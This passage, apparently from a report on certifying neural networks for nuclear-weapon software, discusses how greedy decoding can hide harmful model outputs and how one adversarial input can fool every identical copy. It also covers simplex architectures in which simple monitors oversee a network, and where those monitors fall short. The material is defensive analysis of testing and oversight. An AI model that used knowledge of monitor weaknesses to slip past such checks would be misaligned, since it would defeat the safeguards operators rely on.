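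*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) suggests bounding the probability of failure, certifying individual components, or giving a guarantee that holds only under stated conditions when full certification is infeasible. None of these alternatives fits the Air Force process easily. According to an attachment to the manual, individual components of nuclear critical software can't be certified, because components that are safe alone may be unsafe together. A conditional guarantee would have to cover credible abnormal conditions such as fire. A probability bound could at best support a request for a deviation.

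### The case against deterministic inference

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that deterministic inference can make a language model look safer than it is. A model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, but greedy decoding produces only one. If that answer is harmless, a test detects no risk, even if the model would often give a harmful answer under random sampling.

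If each sampled answer has a probability *q* of being harmful, the chance that at least one of *k* independent samples is harmful is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

With *q* at 1% and 16 samples, this is about 15%. A greedy test of the same prompt could report zero every time.

The paper's table shows a large difference between greedy decoding and sampling for seven models, but its caption describes the results as coming from simulations. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, greedy decoding gives harmful answers to 3% of prompts designed to provoke them, while at least one of eight samples is harmful for 28% of the prompts. These figures illustrate the argument but don't show how often real models fail this way.

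The paper also reports that random sampling reveals abilities that don't appear with greedy decoding. Another table, also labeled as simulated, lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill's accuracy on reasoning problems as 67% with greedy decoding and 82% with 16 samples. The 16-sample score counts a problem as solved if any of the answers is right, but a commander who received 16 different answers wouldn't know which one to trust.

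Much of the argument is about greedy decoding rather than bit-exact inference. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish deliberate sampling from accidental rounding differences, and batch-invariant kernels remove only the rounding differences. On a bit-exact system, a verification team can sample 1,000 answers with 1,000 recorded seeds, then replay any harmful answer exactly. Rounding differences would be a poor substitute for sampling, since they mostly affect near-ties and don't follow the model's probabilities.

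Fixed output can still convey uncertainty, because the logits are also repeatable and show how close the second choice was. Two classifiers that always answer "launch", one with 51% confidence and the other with 99%, are equally repeatable, but a verifier who records only the label can't tell them apart.

The case against determinism is strongest when the fielded system samples at random, because verifiers who test it only with greedy decoding aren't testing what operators will use. If the fielded system is greedy too, a harmful answer found only by sampling can't appear for the same prompt. That answer is still a useful warning, because a slightly different wording might make it the most likely one. Verifiers should then test many wordings as well as many seeds.

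Identical copies of a deterministic system unavoidably share its weaknesses. As Joshi and colleagues note, once an attacker finds an input that reliably fools one copy, the same input fools them all. An entire fleet of weapons could fail together. Random variation in rounding offers little protection, because an attacker would look for an input that the network gets wrong by a wide margin. Using several different networks might help, though each would need its own verification.

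The paper calls deterministic modes "indispensable for debugging, regression testing" and exact repetition of some training methods, so it doesn't reject determinism for the work that certifiers do. It objects to using identical output as the normal standard for deploying and judging language models.

### Keeping the network outside the critical path

A program office can avoid many of these problems by using the network only where it can't send or alter a critical signal. The most restrictive arrangement is the one-way link described earlier, which lets the network read the weapon's status but send nothing back. The network might use the status data to predict when a part needs maintenance.

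Developers can then update the network frequently, but independent verifiers have to confirm that the updated software can't affect the nuclear critical software, and the office has to run automated regression tests on every release. The Safety Center may still order a new NSATE or NSCCA of the nuclear critical software if enough changes accumulate outside it. Repeatable inference is a convenience here because a test that fails at random can delay a release without revealing a defect.

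Another option is to limit the network to blocking signals. Under the manual's guidelines, a navigation component doesn't need an NSATE if its information can only block a critical signal, particularly launch or release, and plays no part in navigation validation. A network could compare the ground below an aircraft with a map and prevent release if they didn't match. In this design, how the network is wired into the system matters more than what it has learned. It must not be able to restore permission or block a safing command.

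Wrongly blocking the weapon's authorized release is generally a reliability problem, but determinism would still help the crew and investigators find the cause. They could replay the recorded images to check whether the network, the camera or the map was at fault.

In a simplex architecture, a neural network controls a system while simpler software monitors its output and hands control to a conventional backup if the output looks unsafe. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) recommends this general kind of monitoring to complement proofs and tests done before deployment. AVSI, an aerospace research group, asks under what conditions a simplex architecture can't work.

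A monitor is less useful when there is no simple way to check the network's output. It can compare a network's position estimate with one from an inertial navigation system and reject it if they are ten kilometres apart. But it can't easily check whether a bright spot is a missile, because if a simple program could do that, the network would be unnecessary. The monitor also needs verification as strict as its role requires, which in a weapon would probably include a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA). Bit-exact inference lets engineers replay each case in which the monitor intervened or should have, but it doesn't improve the monitor's rule.

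Many decision-support networks are outside the critical path because a person stands between them and the weapon. Determinism has a benefit here that the software rules don't mention. Two officers who give the same report to the same model get the same summary, so any disagreement between them reflects their own judgement. But a second query can't serve as a second opinion, and an officer who asks again and gets the same wrong answer may take it as confirmation.
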